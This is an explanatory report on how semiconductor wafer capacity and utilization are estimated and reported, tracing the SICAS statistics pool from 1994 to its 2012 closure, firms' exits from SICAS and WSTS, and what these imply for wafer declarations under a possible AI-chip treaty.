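# Industry-wide reporting of semiconductor wafer capacity and utilization: the programs, their record and the lessons for treaty declarations

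## Wafer capacity, utilization and the ways they are reported

Wafer capacity is the number of silicon wafers that a chip plant, or the whole industry, could start processing in a given period. Utilization is the percentage of that number that enters production. Investors, equipment suppliers and governments follow both figures because new plants take years to build and utilization at existing plants tends to give an early sign of a chip shortage or glut. From 1994 until the last quarter of 2011, many of the largest chipmakers voluntarily reported the figures to the Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS) program, which published totals and kept each firm's numbers secret.

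### What a fab does and what it counts

A chip plant, or fab, builds circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines lay down a film of material, print a pattern on it with light and etch away the parts the circuit does not need. They repeat these steps for each layer, so a wafer passes through the same groups of machines many times over several weeks or months. Other plants usually cut the finished wafer into chips, package them and test them.

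A wafer start is one blank wafer entering this process. Fabs count starts rather than chips because the number of good chips on a wafer depends on chip size and on yield, the fraction of chips that work, and firms guard their yields closely.

Integrated device manufacturers, such as Intel, make chips that they have designed themselves, while foundries make chips that other firms have designed. The largest foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Many firms with their own fabs also send work to foundries, so an industry-wide count needs a rule for which firm reports those wafers. Under the rules that SICAS (2009) described, members left out anything they had ordered from other chipmakers, so an outsourced wafer was counted only if the foundry also belonged to the program.

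### Why capacity is an estimate

Anyone with access to a fab's records can count its wafer starts, but its capacity is how many wafers it could have processed, which rests on assumptions. *The chip landscape*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines capacity in the usual way, as the maximum number of wafers that a fab can process in a month, whatever the type of chip, the yield or the chip size. This works as a description of the unit, but the number of wafers a fab can process depends on the type of chip, often heavily.

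Fordyce, Milne and colleagues (2012), in *Illusion of Capacity*, a tutorial for production planners, use an imaginary fab that makes several families of wafer, among them Antelope and Lion. Each wafer uses up a certain amount of time on each group of tools, and each group has only so much time to give. For a fab that makes a single product, the rule is:

capacity = the smallest value, across all tool groups, of (tool time available ÷ tool time needed per wafer)

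A Lion wafer needs 10 units of time on the deep-ultraviolet lithography tools, which print the finer patterns. The fab has 100 such units per period, so it can start 10 Lion wafers, and no other tool group sets a lower limit. An Antelope wafer needs only 5 of those units, but it also needs 2 units on a special tool group that has 30 available, which limits the fab to 15 Antelope wafers. The fab's capacity is therefore 10 or 15 wafers per period, and a manager could defend either figure in good faith. If the fab starts 9 Lion wafers, its utilization is 90 percent on the first figure and 60 percent on the second. A mix can exceed both figures because different tools limit the two families. Starting 15 Antelope wafers leaves enough lithography time for an average of 2.5 Lion wafers, for a total of 17.5.

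In real fabs, not every tool in a group can do every job. In another example from Fordyce and colleagues, three tools offer 30 units of time each and a part needs 2 units. If all three tools could process the part, capacity would be 45 parts. Only two can, so capacity is 30, and it drops to 22.5 if the planner reserves half of one of those two for a different product.

There is also the matter of waiting. Wafers arrive unevenly and machines break down, so queues grow as a fab fills up, slowly at first and then very fast. For a single tool, the tutorial's curve comes to

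cycle time multiplier = 1 + offset + α × u ÷ (1 − u)

where the multiplier compares a wafer's total time in the fab with the time it would take if it never waited, u is utilization, α stands for how irregular the flow is, and the offset covers waiting that nobody can remove. With an offset of 1 and an α of 0.5, a fab at 90 percent utilization takes 6.5 times the bare processing time. To bring that down to 4 times, it has to run at 80 percent. A manager who has promised customers the faster delivery would put the capacity for Lion wafers at 8, not 10, and would regard the idle fifth as part of running the place properly.

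A fab's wafer capacity can fall over the years as it upgrades its process, even if it removes no machines, because newer chips need more passes through the same tools. The research firm TechInsights judged in *Why Micron’s Singapore NAND Expansion Marks a New Phase of Capacity Planning* (2026) that Micron's new memory-chip cleanroom, at roughly $24 billion, was meant less to add output soon than to keep output from falling as processes grew more complex.

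Planners allow for downtime by reducing a machine's theoretical hours to the share they expect it to be fit to run. Eight etching machines running around the clock would provide 1,344 machine-hours a week; if experience suggests that they are fit to run 90 percent of the time, the planner enters about 1,210. Planners use different factors, and a factor that suits one kind of production can give misleading results for another. Naughton (2005) studied Intel's fabs in Ireland as they moved from long runs of a few products to short runs of many, and the thesis warned that the old approximations could lead the company to promise deliveries it could not make.

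The last assumption is the length of the working week. SICAS told its members to assume operation for 24 hours a day, 7 days a week and 52 weeks a year. The World Bank's *Interviewer instructions*, written for a general survey of firms, define full capacity by what a plant could produce "during regular working hours, and under normal and realistic operating conditions". A plant that runs at full output for two eight-hour shifts, five days a week, is full by the World Bank's definition but at 48 percent on a 168-hour week. Most large fabs run around the clock, so the gap is smaller for chips than for products such as furniture, but any comparison between a chip statistic and a general industrial survey has to allow for it.

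All of this affects utilization, because utilization is a count of wafers divided by an estimate of capacity. For the fourth quarter of 2010, Semiconductor Digest's *SICAS 4Q10 data* (2011) gave 1,890.2 thousand wafer starts a week for integrated circuits against a capacity of 2,029.9 thousand, a utilization of 93.1 percent. Some firms divide wafers finished or shipped by capacity instead. Foundries have at times published rates above 100 percent, which is possible only because capacity is an estimate.

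### Converting between wafer sizes

Fabs use wafers of several diameters, so the industry converts wafer counts by area, usually to 200mm (8-inch) equivalents. A 300mm (12-inch) wafer is 1.5 times as wide as a 200mm wafer and so has 2.25 times the area. In the second quarter of 2009, members of SICAS could start 425.8 thousand 300mm wafers a week, or 958.1 thousand 200mm equivalents. The *Interim Report* (2026) of SMIC, a large Chinese foundry, uses the same factor.

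Sources use different wafer sizes and time periods, so their figures are easy to compare wrongly. SICAS counted 200mm equivalents per week and the OECD counts them per month, while TSMC reports its capacity in 12-inch equivalents per year. TSMC's 2025 capacity was more than 17 million of these, which is over 38 million 200mm equivalents a year, or about 735 thousand a week.

Wafer area is a rough stand-in for output. A 300mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200mm one but holds nearly 2.5 times as many chips, because it wastes a smaller share of its surface at the rim. A bigger problem is that area doesn't reflect the node, or generation of manufacturing process, which the industry has historically named by feature size in nanometers (billionths of a meter). A wafer of the most advanced processors and a wafer of simple power switches count equally in a capacity total if they have the same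 diameter. Sorting capacity by node helps, but node labels are imprecise. An annex to the OECD's *The chip landscape* calls feature size a very rough proxy for how advanced a fab's chips are, and the term means different things for different products. In a processor, for example, it is the spacing of the finest metal lines, while in working memory it is the smallest dimension of the storage cell. For flash memory, the industry increasingly counts layers instead.

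### Five ways of reporting

Outsiders can learn these figures through five kinds of arrangement, which differ mainly in who has to speak and who gets to listen.

| Arrangement | Who reports | To whom | Compulsion | Who checks | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pool | Member firms | An aggregator, a third party that adds up the figures | None; members can leave | The aggregator, without legal powers | Members and the public see totals |
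| Commercial database | Nobody has to; analysts gather what they can | The vendor | None | The vendor's own analysts | Subscribers, often fab by fab |
| Company disclosure | Firms with listed shares | Investors, through a regulator or exchange | Securities law | Mainly the firm itself; a regulator may query it | Everyone |
| Statutory survey | Firms that a government office selects | That office | National law | The office | The office sees each firm; the public sees totals |
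| Treaty declaration | Firms report to their government, which declares to the treaty's members | A treaty body or the other states | The treaty binds the state, and national law binds the firm | Inspectors, where the treaty provides for them, and other states by their own means | The other parties, often in confidence |

The pool had the most elaborate secrecy. Members of SICAS, 27 firms in 2009, sent their capacity and actual wafer starts to third parties in each region, and a central aggregator combined the results. Everyone else, including the members, could learn only the world total. This gave the program figures from the firms' own books under a common definition, which no outside analyst can match. Its main weakness was coverage, the share of world capacity that the reporting firms own, because any firm could choose not to take part.

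A commercial database has wider coverage, but its numbers are less certain. *World Fab Forecast* (2026), published by SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, lists 1,612 facilities and production lines, including 150 future ones. A single-user subscription costs non-members $11,100. SEMI says it talks to company executives, visits sites, and reads financial statements and press releases. Its analysts estimate what these sources don't provide. The OECD, which built its own database largely on SEMI's, calls such figures "educated guesses" and doesn't give error margins because there is no set of direct observations to compare them with.

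Securities law requires public companies to disclose some of the same information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires many foreign firms with shares listed in the United States to file an annual report on *Form 20-F*, and the 2008 version called for the "productive capacity and extent of utilization" of material facilities. It prescribed no formula for either, and a firm can satisfy many readers with one company-wide number. An exchange that publishes a filing has not necessarily checked it. *Reports 2025 Fourth Quarter Results* (2026), a filing by the Chinese foundry Hua Hong Semiconductor, opens with the standard Hong Kong notice that the exchange takes no position on the filing's accuracy or completeness. Firms without listed shares have no comparable duty to disclose this information to the investing public.

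The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026) draws on a statutory survey that also reaches them. The survey covers about 110,000 industrial enterprises every quarter. The bureau surveys all the large and medium-sized ones above its size threshold, samples the smaller ones and extrapolates. That is far more firms than any chip program has had, but the survey covers industry as a whole, and a national utilization rate is little help to someone who wants to know how many wafers a particular fab started.

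In a treaty declaration, the state itself is responsible for the figure, and the readers are other states, some of them rivals. Such declarations have only been proposed for wafers. Parties to a treaty limiting AI chips would need to know roughly how many the world was making, and wafer starts at the advanced nodes set an upper bound on that number. Unused capacity would also matter, because it indicates how quickly a state could break the limit once it decided to.

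Compulsory reporting might do better or worse than the voluntary record suggests. Coverage should be better, because a firm with a legal duty to report cannot withdraw as SICAS's Taiwanese members did in 2011. But accuracy could be worse, because firms would have more reason to misstate their capacity. A firm in a voluntary pool probably had little to gain from distorting a figure that would be added into a world total, while a firm whose output a treaty caps would care whether its capacity is recorded as 10 Lion wafers or 15 Antelope wafers.

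## The SICAS program from 1994 to 2011 and what it published

SICAS began work in 1994 and published its last figures in February 2012. In August 2009, it issued an explanation in Japanese of how the program worked, along with the data for that year's second quarter. Representatives elected by the member firms ran the program, with a secretariat in the Netherlands. Five trade associations supported it, one each from Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. The program's Japanese branch started in January 1995 and became a subcommittee of JEITA, Japan's electronics industry association, in April 2006.

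Joining was voluntary and open to any chipmaker, even one outside the five associations. Anyone could get the quarterly results from the associations, and the program's website carried all past results. Members saw only these published totals, so a chipmaker that stayed out could learn as much about the industry as one that reported, without disclosing its own figures.

SICAS said it collected the data because chip technology was changing fast, each generation required more investment than the last, and firms deciding whether to build needed timely and reliable figures on the industry's existing capacity.

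### From the fab to the published total

Each quarter, every member added up the capacity and actual wafer starts of all its fabs worldwide, including those of its subsidiaries. It excluded outsourced wafers and converted the totals to weekly averages in thousands of wafers, so a firm that started 650,000 wafers over a 13-week quarter would enter 50. Regional collectors passed the figures to the central aggregator.

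This procedure protected members well but limited what anyone could learn from the results. Each firm filed a single worldwide figure, so the returns SICAS described had no breakdown by country, and the regions in the procedure were only the collectors' territories. A weekly average also hides changes within the quarter. A fab that ran full for two months and stood idle for the third would appear about 67 percent utilized, the same as one that ran at two-thirds of its capacity throughout.

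Members had to break their figures down by type of product. The total for all semiconductors was the sum of integrated circuits and discretes, which are single components such as power transistors. Integrated circuits were divided into bipolar chips, which use an older kind of transistor, and MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor) chips, which made up 97 percent of integrated-circuit capacity in 2009. SICAS counted bipolar wafers in 5-inch equivalents and MOS wafers in 8-inch equivalents, so the two had to be converted to a common size before they could be added, because a 5-inch wafer has 39 percent of the area of an 8-inch one.

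SICAS divided only MOS capacity into size classes, of which there were eight by 2009. The coarsest covered everything at 0.7 micron (700 nanometers) and above, the next six had lower limits of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08 micron, and the finest covered everything below 0.08 micron. Because the finest class had no lower limit, it grew as the technology advanced, and SICAS had to keep dividing it. Until the middle of 2007 it covered everything below 0.12 micron. SICAS split that class at 0.08 micron in the third quarter, when its capacity was 934.8 thousand wafers a week, according to Semiconductor Digest (2007), or 46 percent of all MOS capacity. Three years later, the capacity of a class below 0.06 micron had reached 930.3 thousand wafers a week.

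A figure covering nearly half of the members' capacity is too broad to follow the most advanced chips closely. Splitting the class earlier would have made the data more precise. But only a few firms can build at the newest node, and the fewer firms a class contains, the easier it is to guess what each is doing.

Members also reported separately on 200mm wafers and, from the first quarter of 2004, on 300mm wafers. The data included a line for foundry wafers.

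### What the figures captured

Results came out about two months after the end of each quarter, and the trade press followed them closely. In Clarke and LaPedus (2005), *IC manufacturing utilization dropped in Q1*, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies took a third straight fall in utilization as a sign that chip buyers were running down their inventories. Semiconductor Digest (2006) and Silicon Semiconductor's *IC capacity nears 100%* (2010) covered the results at two later points in the cycle. The table compares some of the published quarters, with capacity in thousands of 200mm-equivalent wafers per week.

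| Quarter | IC capacity | IC utilization | Foundry utilization | 300mm utilization | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Q 2005 | 1,508.3 | 84.8% | 75.2% | 92.8% | Clarke and LaPedus; capacity from Semiconductor Digest |
| 2Q 2006 | 1,744.4 | 91.2% | 94.2% | not reported there | Semiconductor Digest |
| 3Q 2007 | 2,102.1 | 89.6% | 94.2% | not reported there | Semiconductor Digest |
| 1Q 2009 | 1,995.0 | 56.8% | 50.1% | 72.8% | SICAS |
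| 2Q 2009 | 1,920.9 | 77.8% | 83.1% | 91.9% | SICAS |
| 2Q 2010 | not reported there | 95.6% | 98.9% | 98.4% | Silicon Semiconductor |
| 4Q 2010 | 2,029.9 | 93.1% | 97.7% | about 97% | Semiconductor Digest |

Capacity normally moves slowly and in one direction, while wafer starts follow demand. Between the first quarter of 2004 and the third quarter of 2007, members' capacity for integrated circuits rose every quarter, by 53 percent in all. Wafer starts dropped once, by 6.3 percent in the last quarter of 2004. Firms were finishing expansions they had begun earlier, so capacity still grew 0.8 percent that quarter, and utilization fell from 92.5 to 86.0 percent.

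The financial crisis interrupted this pattern. Capacity fell for three consecutive quarters from the end of 2008, and by the second quarter of 2009 it was 12.6 percent lower than a year before. This decline slightly inflated the utilization figures for 2009. Multiplying capacity by utilization gives about 1,133 thousand wafer starts a week in the first quarter and 1,494 thousand in the second, a rise of about 32 percent. If capacity had stayed at its first-quarter level, utilization would have recovered to 74.9 percent instead of 77.8, so roughly 3 of the 21 points of recovery came from the reduction in capacity.

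The breakdown by wafer size shows that 300mm lines ran at 72.8 percent of capacity in the first quarter of 2009. Lines for smaller wafers, calculated by subtracting the 300mm lines from the MOS total, ran at only about 41 percent. A quarter later the two rates were 91.9 and about 64 percent. The most modern lines were by then close to full, though someone who had only the headline figure of 77.8 percent might have concluded that chipmakers had plenty of room everywhere. Members were also shedding old capacity faster than new, with 200mm capacity shrinking by 7.3 percent in the second quarter and 300mm capacity by 1.6 percent.

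Foundry utilization swung even more widely than that of the industry as a whole. It rose from 50.1 percent to 83.1 percent in a single quarter and reached 98.9 percent a year later, in the second quarter of 2010. Utilization for all integrated circuits was then at its highest since the third quarter of 2000, when it was 96.4 percent.

Because the program kept to a schedule and a fixed definition, forecasters could also check their predictions against its figures. The research firm Semiconductor Intelligence expected utilization to rise further, to 96 percent in the fourth quarter of 2010. Silicon Semiconductor reported the firm's reasoning that, although shipments of chipmaking equipment had tripled in a year to $6.9 billion a quarter, the machines would not add much capacity until 2011. But capacity rose by almost 4 percent in the fourth quarter and wafer starts by only 1.7 percent, so utilization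 fell to 93.1 percent.

### How far the figures could be checked

SICAS set out its confidentiality rules in some detail in 2009 but described no audit of members' returns, and the trade-press reports from 2005 to 2012 mention none either. Only the collecting agencies saw individual returns, so only they could have questioned them. They may have done so routinely, for instance by asking about a sudden jump from one quarter to the next, but there is no published account of it.

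A distorted return would not have been visible in the totals either, so combining the returns would have protected a dishonest member as well as the honest ones. Suppose that the members together have capacity for 100 wafers and start 90. One member has capacity for 5 of the 100 but reports 6, perhaps because it has assumed an easier product mix. The total rises to 101 and utilization falls from 90 percent to 89.1 percent, well within the ordinary movement from quarter to quarter.

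Published figures changed little over time, which is some indirect evidence of their quality. Semiconductor Digest's figures for capacity and wafer starts in the second quarter of 2006 were identical when it printed them again 14 months later. Capacity growth for the second and third quarters of 2007 was first published as 5.0 and 5.8 percent, and had been revised to 5.3 and 6.1 percent by 2009. Revisions this small suggest that members were reporting from settled records, but they do not show that anyone had verified those records, since a firm that applies the same generous assumption every quarter never needs to revise its figures.

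Outside estimates match the SICAS figures less closely. Silicon Semiconductor's *Capacity set to rise* (2009) reported that the market research firm iSuppli put utilization of the world's semiconductor capacity at 49 percent for the first quarter of 2009. The comparable SICAS figure, for all semiconductors, was 55.6 percent. Coverage could explain part of the difference, because iSuppli was estimating the whole industry and SICAS counted only its members. In EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012), Bill McClean, president of the research firm IC Insights, estimated that members had owned about 70 percent of world capacity before the Taiwanese firms left in 2011. If that share also held in 2009, both utilization figures could be right only if the remaining 30 percent ran at about 34 percent. That isn't impossible in the worst quarter of a severe slump, but it is low enough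 to suggest that iSuppli and SICAS were also measuring somewhat different things.

The foundry figures for the same quarter are further apart. In *Semiconductor Capacity Utilization Rising*, the analyst Bill Jewell (2014) divided wafer shipments from TSMC and UMC, the two largest foundries, by the companies' disclosed capacity and got 35 percent. SICAS reported 50.1 percent for all the foundry wafers its members made. Timing probably explains this gap. Shipments early in 2009 came partly from wafers started in the last months of 2008, while SICAS counted wafers started during the quarter itself, when a recovery may already have begun. Jewell warned that differences in definition and timing could affect his ratio, which exceeded 100 percent in some quarters. The two measures did move together, and both had risen to about 100 percent by the second quarter of 2010.

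None of these comparisons shows an error in the SICAS figures. But they mean that the figures, although published with decimals, were precise mainly as a record of change, because members' definitions stayed the same while their orders rose and fell. The level of utilization in any one quarter depended on capacity figures that nobody outside the program could inspect.

### The break in 2011

According to Jewell, the last complete data were for the first quarter of 2011. When the second-quarter figures came out, the membership list no longer included TSMC, UMC or Nanya Technology, a Taiwanese maker of memory chips. TSMC had revenue of $13.3 billion in 2010, and UMC had $4.0 billion. A post on the industry site SemiWiki pointed out the change in membership on October 19, 2011. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) warned that most categories could no longer be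 compared with earlier quarters.

SICAS's "world" totals covered only its members, wherever their fabs stood, so a total could shrink because a fab closed or because a firm stopped reporting. Reported capacity for all semiconductors fell 8 percent, from 2,228 thousand wafers a week in the fourth quarter of 2010 to 2,040 thousand in the fourth quarter of 2011, but it would be misleading to treat this as a measure of the change in world capacity.

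McClean's estimates of coverage make it possible to separate the two. EE Times reported his figures as 88 percent of world capacity in the 1990s, when the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) first published the report, 70 percent just before the Taiwanese firms withdrew and 57 percent afterwards. Dividing each total by the coverage at the time gives an estimate for the whole world:

fourth quarter of 2010: 2,228 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 3,180 thousand wafers a week

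fourth quarter of 2011: 2,040 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 3,580 thousand wafers a week

On this calculation world capacity grew by about 12 percent while the published total fell by 8.

The 12 percent is rough because McClean's percentages are round, and a half-point of rounding in each would allow anything from about 11 to 14 percent. It is also on the high side, because SICAS members had last recorded annual growth of about that size before the financial crisis, and their capacity was rising by only about 2 percent a quarter at the end of 2011. It is much more certain that world capacity grew. For it to have stood still, the remaining members would have had to own 64 percent of it, 7 points more than McClean thought.

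The size of the gap is also consistent with which firms left. A drop in coverage from 70 to 57 percent corresponds to about 410 thousand wafers a week at the end of 2010. Foundry wafers then made up 21.9 percent of members' capacity, or well over 400 thousand a week, and the world's two largest foundry companies had just left, along with a memory maker. The change of membership was therefore large enough to account for the whole published fall, though this doesn't prove McClean right, since other foundries may have stayed in and nobody has published the three firms' returns.

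The departures also affected utilization, though less. The published rate for all semiconductors fell from 92.9 percent in the fourth quarter of 2010 to 86.2 percent a year later, when Jewell's ratio for TSMC and UMC was below 80 percent. If the missing firms had still been reporting, with the weight that McClean's figures imply, the published rate would probably have been about 85 percent or a little lower. The published figures therefore showed most of the real fall, and the membership change hid a small part of it. The late utilization rates are more usable than the late capacity totals, because losing reporters changes a rate little if their utilization is close to everyone else's, but it always lowers a total.

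The Taiwanese exit was sudden and drew an outcry, but the program had already lost more coverage gradually. By McClean's estimates, coverage fell 18 points between the 1990s and 2011, then another 13 points with the exit. EE Times gave no breakdown of the earlier decline. Firms may have left without much notice, or non-members may have built capacity faster than members did. Either way, the gradual loss distorts the long series and is easy to miss because it produces no visible step. If members' capacity had doubled over those years while their share of world capacity fell from 88 to 70 percent, world capacity would have grown by a factor of about 2.5.

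### Closure

The SIA, which distributed the results in the United States, released the data for the fourth quarter of 2011 on February 29, 2012. A notice on each page announced that there would be no reports from the first quarter of 2012 onward because of "significant changes in the SICAS program participation base in 2011."

News reports at first treated this as the SIA's decision. The next day its president, Brian Toohey, corrected them, according to EE Times' *SIA committed to data programs, says chief*. Toohey said that SICAS was a separate organization with its own members, and that its own executive committee had decided to stop publishing. He said the SIA could encourage its members to take part, but participation was a matter for the members and the program.

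The SIA had tried during 2011 to bring TSMC back, and Toohey said the association now needed to find a way to fill the gap. Almost three years later, Jewell wrote that no reliable figures for global capacity had been available since SICAS disbanded, and instead pieced together a trend from the foundries' own disclosures and US government statistics.

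## What firms said about joining and leaving the pools

No chipmaker seems to have published its reasons for joining SICAS. The program's stated rationale was that firms needed figures on existing capacity when deciding whether to build. That doesn't explain why any particular firm would report, since non-members got the same results.

There is more evidence from a related program, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a reporting pool for chip sales that began in the mid-1980s. Each month, members report their billings in dollars and units for every type of chip they sell. WSTS lost two of its best-known members within a year of the Taiwanese exit from SICAS, but it is still running.

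### What membership offered

In *Semiconductor market insights* (2024), a set of slides for potential members, WSTS presents speed as the main attraction of joining. Members get each month's sales, broken down by product and region, within four weeks of the month's end. WSTS argues that this lets a firm see the market turn early, and gives the example of mid-2022, when growth rates fell below their average. Turning points are always clearer in hindsight, and the slides are meant to recruit members, but a firm about to order equipment would plainly want such figures. WSTS also presents membership as far cheaper than hiring analysts.

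Members also vote on how WSTS defines its product categories. In 2023 WSTS added categories for power chips made from silicon carbide and gallium nitride, two newer materials. The vote matters to members because the width of a category determines how much others can learn about the firms in it from the category's total.

The terms in WSTS's *Membership* include the phrase "who contributes may benefit", and WSTS applies this principle even among members. All members must report their billings monthly, their sales to the car industry quarterly and their customers' uses for the chips annually, and all of them see the results. Reporting sales by country is optional, and only the firms that do it receive the country figures. According to WSTS's *Overview*, outsiders can buy subscriptions from licensed distributors, but it is unclear from the wording whether this includes a chipmaker that could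 report but prefers not to. SICAS had no comparable leverage over its members.

WSTS also describes how it checks the data, which SICAS did not do in its 2009 explanation. Regional agents check each firm's return for completeness, consistency and plausibility, and ask the firm about anything odd. They remove the firms' identities before a worldwide agent checks the figures again and adds them up. WSTS never sees an individual return. The agents can catch mistakes, but probably not a firm that misreports consistently.

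EE Times' 2012 commentary *Why it's wrong for Intel and AMD to abandon WSTS* gives a political reason for pooling data. It argues that without WSTS data, the SIA would have had almost no data to support its case in negotiations during the trade disputes between the United States and Japan in the 1980s and early 1990s. This is a journalist's view, in a piece written to shame Intel, and no firm is on record as having joined for that reason. If the view is right, part of the motive for reporting faded with the disputes. The commentary notes that by 2012 the American industry no longer had an obvious adversary.

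### Three Taiwanese firms leave SICAS

Of the three firms that left SICAS in 2011, TSMC gave the fullest explanation, in an email to EE Times on the day the program's last report came out in February 2012. A spokeswoman wrote that TSMC had stopped providing detailed capacity information, such as capacity by node and type of technology, because it considered such details trade secrets. She added that the company still gave general information on utilization with its quarterly results.

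TSMC's later disclosures are consistent with this. Design & Reuse pointed out in December 2011 that TSMC and UMC still reported wafer capacity in their quarterly releases, and that adding those figures to the SICAS data made the total for integrated circuits more comparable with earlier quarters. Most of the finer categories still could not be compared with earlier quarters, so the public had mainly lost the kind of detail that TSMC said it wanted to protect.

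But her explanation is incomplete. TSMC had been a SICAS member until early 2011, and its capacity by node was presumably just as sensitive then, so something else must have changed, though she didn't say what. SICAS also published only totals, which would expose a firm's secrets only if an outsider could work out the firm's figures from them, or if a collecting agency leaked those figures.

McClean, the IC Insights analyst, speculated when the firms withdrew that TSMC and UMC held so much of the world's foundry capacity that they no longer wanted such detailed information on their manufacturing published every quarter. This is plausible, because the capacity that left with the three firms was not much smaller than the entire SICAS foundry line. Nanya's share of the withdrawn capacity is unknown, but TSMC and UMC probably made up most of the foundry line. Still, McClean was inferring a motive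 from market shares, which TSMC's email did not mention.

UMC gave a different reason. Its spokesman told EE Times that UMC left after TSMC did, because it would have been the only Taiwanese merchant foundry in the survey and the results would have reflected "a data pool of one." This doesn't quite match the figures SICAS published. They had no separate total for Taiwan, and the foundry line included wafers that members in other countries made for customers. UMC would have been alone in that line only if no other member did foundry work. The spokesman may have meant that UMC would have dominated what was left, or been thinking of the figures as the Taiwanese collector saw them. Both firms were missing from the same quarter's list, so UMC never found out how much the figures would have revealed about it without TSMC.

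Nanya seems to have given no public reason. EE Times listed it among the firms that left but quoted nobody from the company. Nanya made memory chips, in a market with several much larger producers, so neither McClean's argument nor UMC's applies to it. All three firms were Taiwanese, so they might have left for a shared reason, such as a problem with how the data were collected in Taiwan. Nobody has backed this guess with evidence.

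### Intel and AMD leave WSTS

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Intel's only serious competitor in processors for personal computers, left WSTS in late 2011, and by February 28, 2012 Intel had confirmed that it had left too. In EE Times' *Intel, AMD pull out of WSTS*, an AMD spokesman said the company was always evaluating its memberships and had decided not to renew this one. Intel's spokesman said it weighed its needs against the benefits of each membership and had decided that WSTS was "no longer a fit for us."

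A day later EE Times reported that, according to both spokesmen, participation was no longer of value to the firms. That is a fair reading of Intel's statement, which mentions benefits. AMD's quoted words include no reason, so EE Times may have based its claim about AMD on remarks it didn't print.

EE Times reported that the Wall Street Journal had cited analysts who believed AMD's departure had made the data worthless to Intel. Intel had more than 80 percent of world microprocessor sales. McClean put the two firms' combined share at about 90 percent, and Brian Toohey, the SIA's president, put it at nearly 100. Without AMD, the microprocessor total would have consisted largely of Intel's own sales, so Intel would have learned little from it and revealed a good deal about itself to everyone else.

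This explanation fits AMD less well, because it left while Intel was still reporting and so gave up a monthly view of a much larger rival. AMD may have cared more about limiting what Intel could learn about it, or it may simply have wanted to save a little money.

McClean disagreed with Intel's decision. He told EE Times that Intel stood to gain from a strong independent database because it also sold flash memory and was trying to enter other markets. He lobbied his contacts at Intel to reverse the decision.

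### How WSTS carried on

WSTS had faced a similar problem in 2004, when two firms, Xilinx and Altera, together held more than 90 percent of the market for programmable logic, chips that customers configure after buying them. Both were concerned about the category, and WSTS merged it with standard-cell logic, which mixed their sales with those of other firms. Toohey cited the episode, which McClean had described, as a sign that WSTS could adapt. In 2012 McClean proposed merging two or three categories in the same way to bring back Intel, even if AMD stayed out.

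The merger did not keep both firms reporting permanently. Semico Research's *Intel Leaves WSTS*, written the week the news broke, lists Altera among the large companies that did not report, along with Qualcomm, Broadcom and Apple. Semico estimated that these four, Intel and AMD accounted for more than a quarter of the world's chip revenue. Semico sells its own forecasts and had an interest in making the pool look dispensable, but the list suggests that WSTS was used to working without some large companies.

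The market analyst Mike Cowan feared that Intel's exit could make WSTS unusable as a source of monthly data, but no mass departure followed. The program's Japan council, WSTS日本協議会, reported 55 members in June 2012 in its forecast release *WSTS 2012年春季半導体市場予測について* (2012), and the same number that November in *WSTS 2012年秋季半導体市場予測について* (2012). WSTS had claimed 62 members on its website in February, but it had also claimed there that all of the top 20 chipmakers belonged, so the site was probably out of date. By December 2025 membership had fallen only to 50, according to the council's *WSTS 2025年秋季半導体市場予測について* (2025).

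Two features helped WSTS absorb the loss. Toohey put microprocessors at only 15 percent of the sales WSTS reported, and McClean expected minimal damage to the rest. WSTS also estimates the sales of firms that don't report. *Did Intel just break my glasses?*, an *EE Times* opinion piece from that year, describes the method as scaling up the members' raw numbers by a factor checked against other market research. SICAS totals included no such adjustment.

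WSTS's *Member Companies* listed 49 names in March 2026. Intel and AMD were not among them, so if either rejoined after 2012, it had left again by then. Nvidia, Broadcom, Qualcomm, MediaTek and the memory maker Kioxia were also missing. The list included Taiwan Semiconductor Co., which is a different company from TSMC. TSMC makes chips for other firms, so it falls outside a program for firms that design and sell their own.

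The headcount therefore probably overstates WSTS's coverage. In *WSTS 2026年春季半導体市場予測について* (2026), the Japan council put the 2025 chip market at $795.6 billion, including $299.5 billion for logic, the category that includes the graphics processors used for AI, and $84.9 billion for microprocessors and related chips. Those two categories made up 48 percent of the market, and many of their largest sellers are outside the pool. WSTS can estimate much of what is missing because listed companies publish their revenue. An aggregator of wafer figures could estimate less, since few firms publish their capacity by node.

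### The end of the book-to-bill ratio

A pool can also lose a type of data while keeping its members. From 1978 the SIA published a monthly book-to-bill ratio for the Americas, the value of new chip orders divided by the value of chips billed. Investors treated a ratio above 1 as a sign of growth.

In January 1997 the SIA replaced it with a worldwide report on billings alone. Tech Monitor (1996) described the change as a move from American to global figures, and complained that without orders the new report was useless for spotting trends. Wider geographical coverage doesn't by itself explain why the SIA dropped orders. The old ratio did have defects. When the last one came out, Tech Monitor called it partial and misleading, and noted that revisions a month later could invalidate what people had written about the first figure.

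In January 2017 SEMI, the trade association for equipment suppliers, also stopped publishing its book-to-bill ratio for North American toolmakers. It gave a clearer reason, which was that some participants had changed how they reported orders (SEMI, 2017). It kept publishing their billings. In both cases the backward-looking figure outlasted the forward-looking one. Capacity falls somewhere between the two, because it describes machines already in place but also shows rivals how much more a firm could soon produce.

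### Weighing the explanations

What the firms did is a better guide to their reasons than what they said, which amounts to a few sentences, mostly from emails to reporters. TSMC's explanation came months after its decision. Spokespeople have every reason to give short, noncommittal answers, and a firm that had left on legal advice, or to gain an edge over a competitor, would be unlikely to tell a trade newspaper. Reporters put their questions to the firms that left, and there is no matching testimony from firms that stayed, so it's impossible to tell from statements alone whether the firms that left valued secrecy more or had more to hide.

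The cost of reporting explains very little about why firms joined or left. EE Times put AMD's annual WSTS fee at $1,700. That figure looks too low, because the 2025 schedule charges $20,000 for a company with AMD's 2011 revenue of $6.57 billion, but even $20,000 would have been about 0.0003 percent of that revenue. The highest fee, for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue, is $26,000. Reporting also takes staff time, but firms this size track their sales by product anyway, and TSMC was already preparing utilization figures for its investors.

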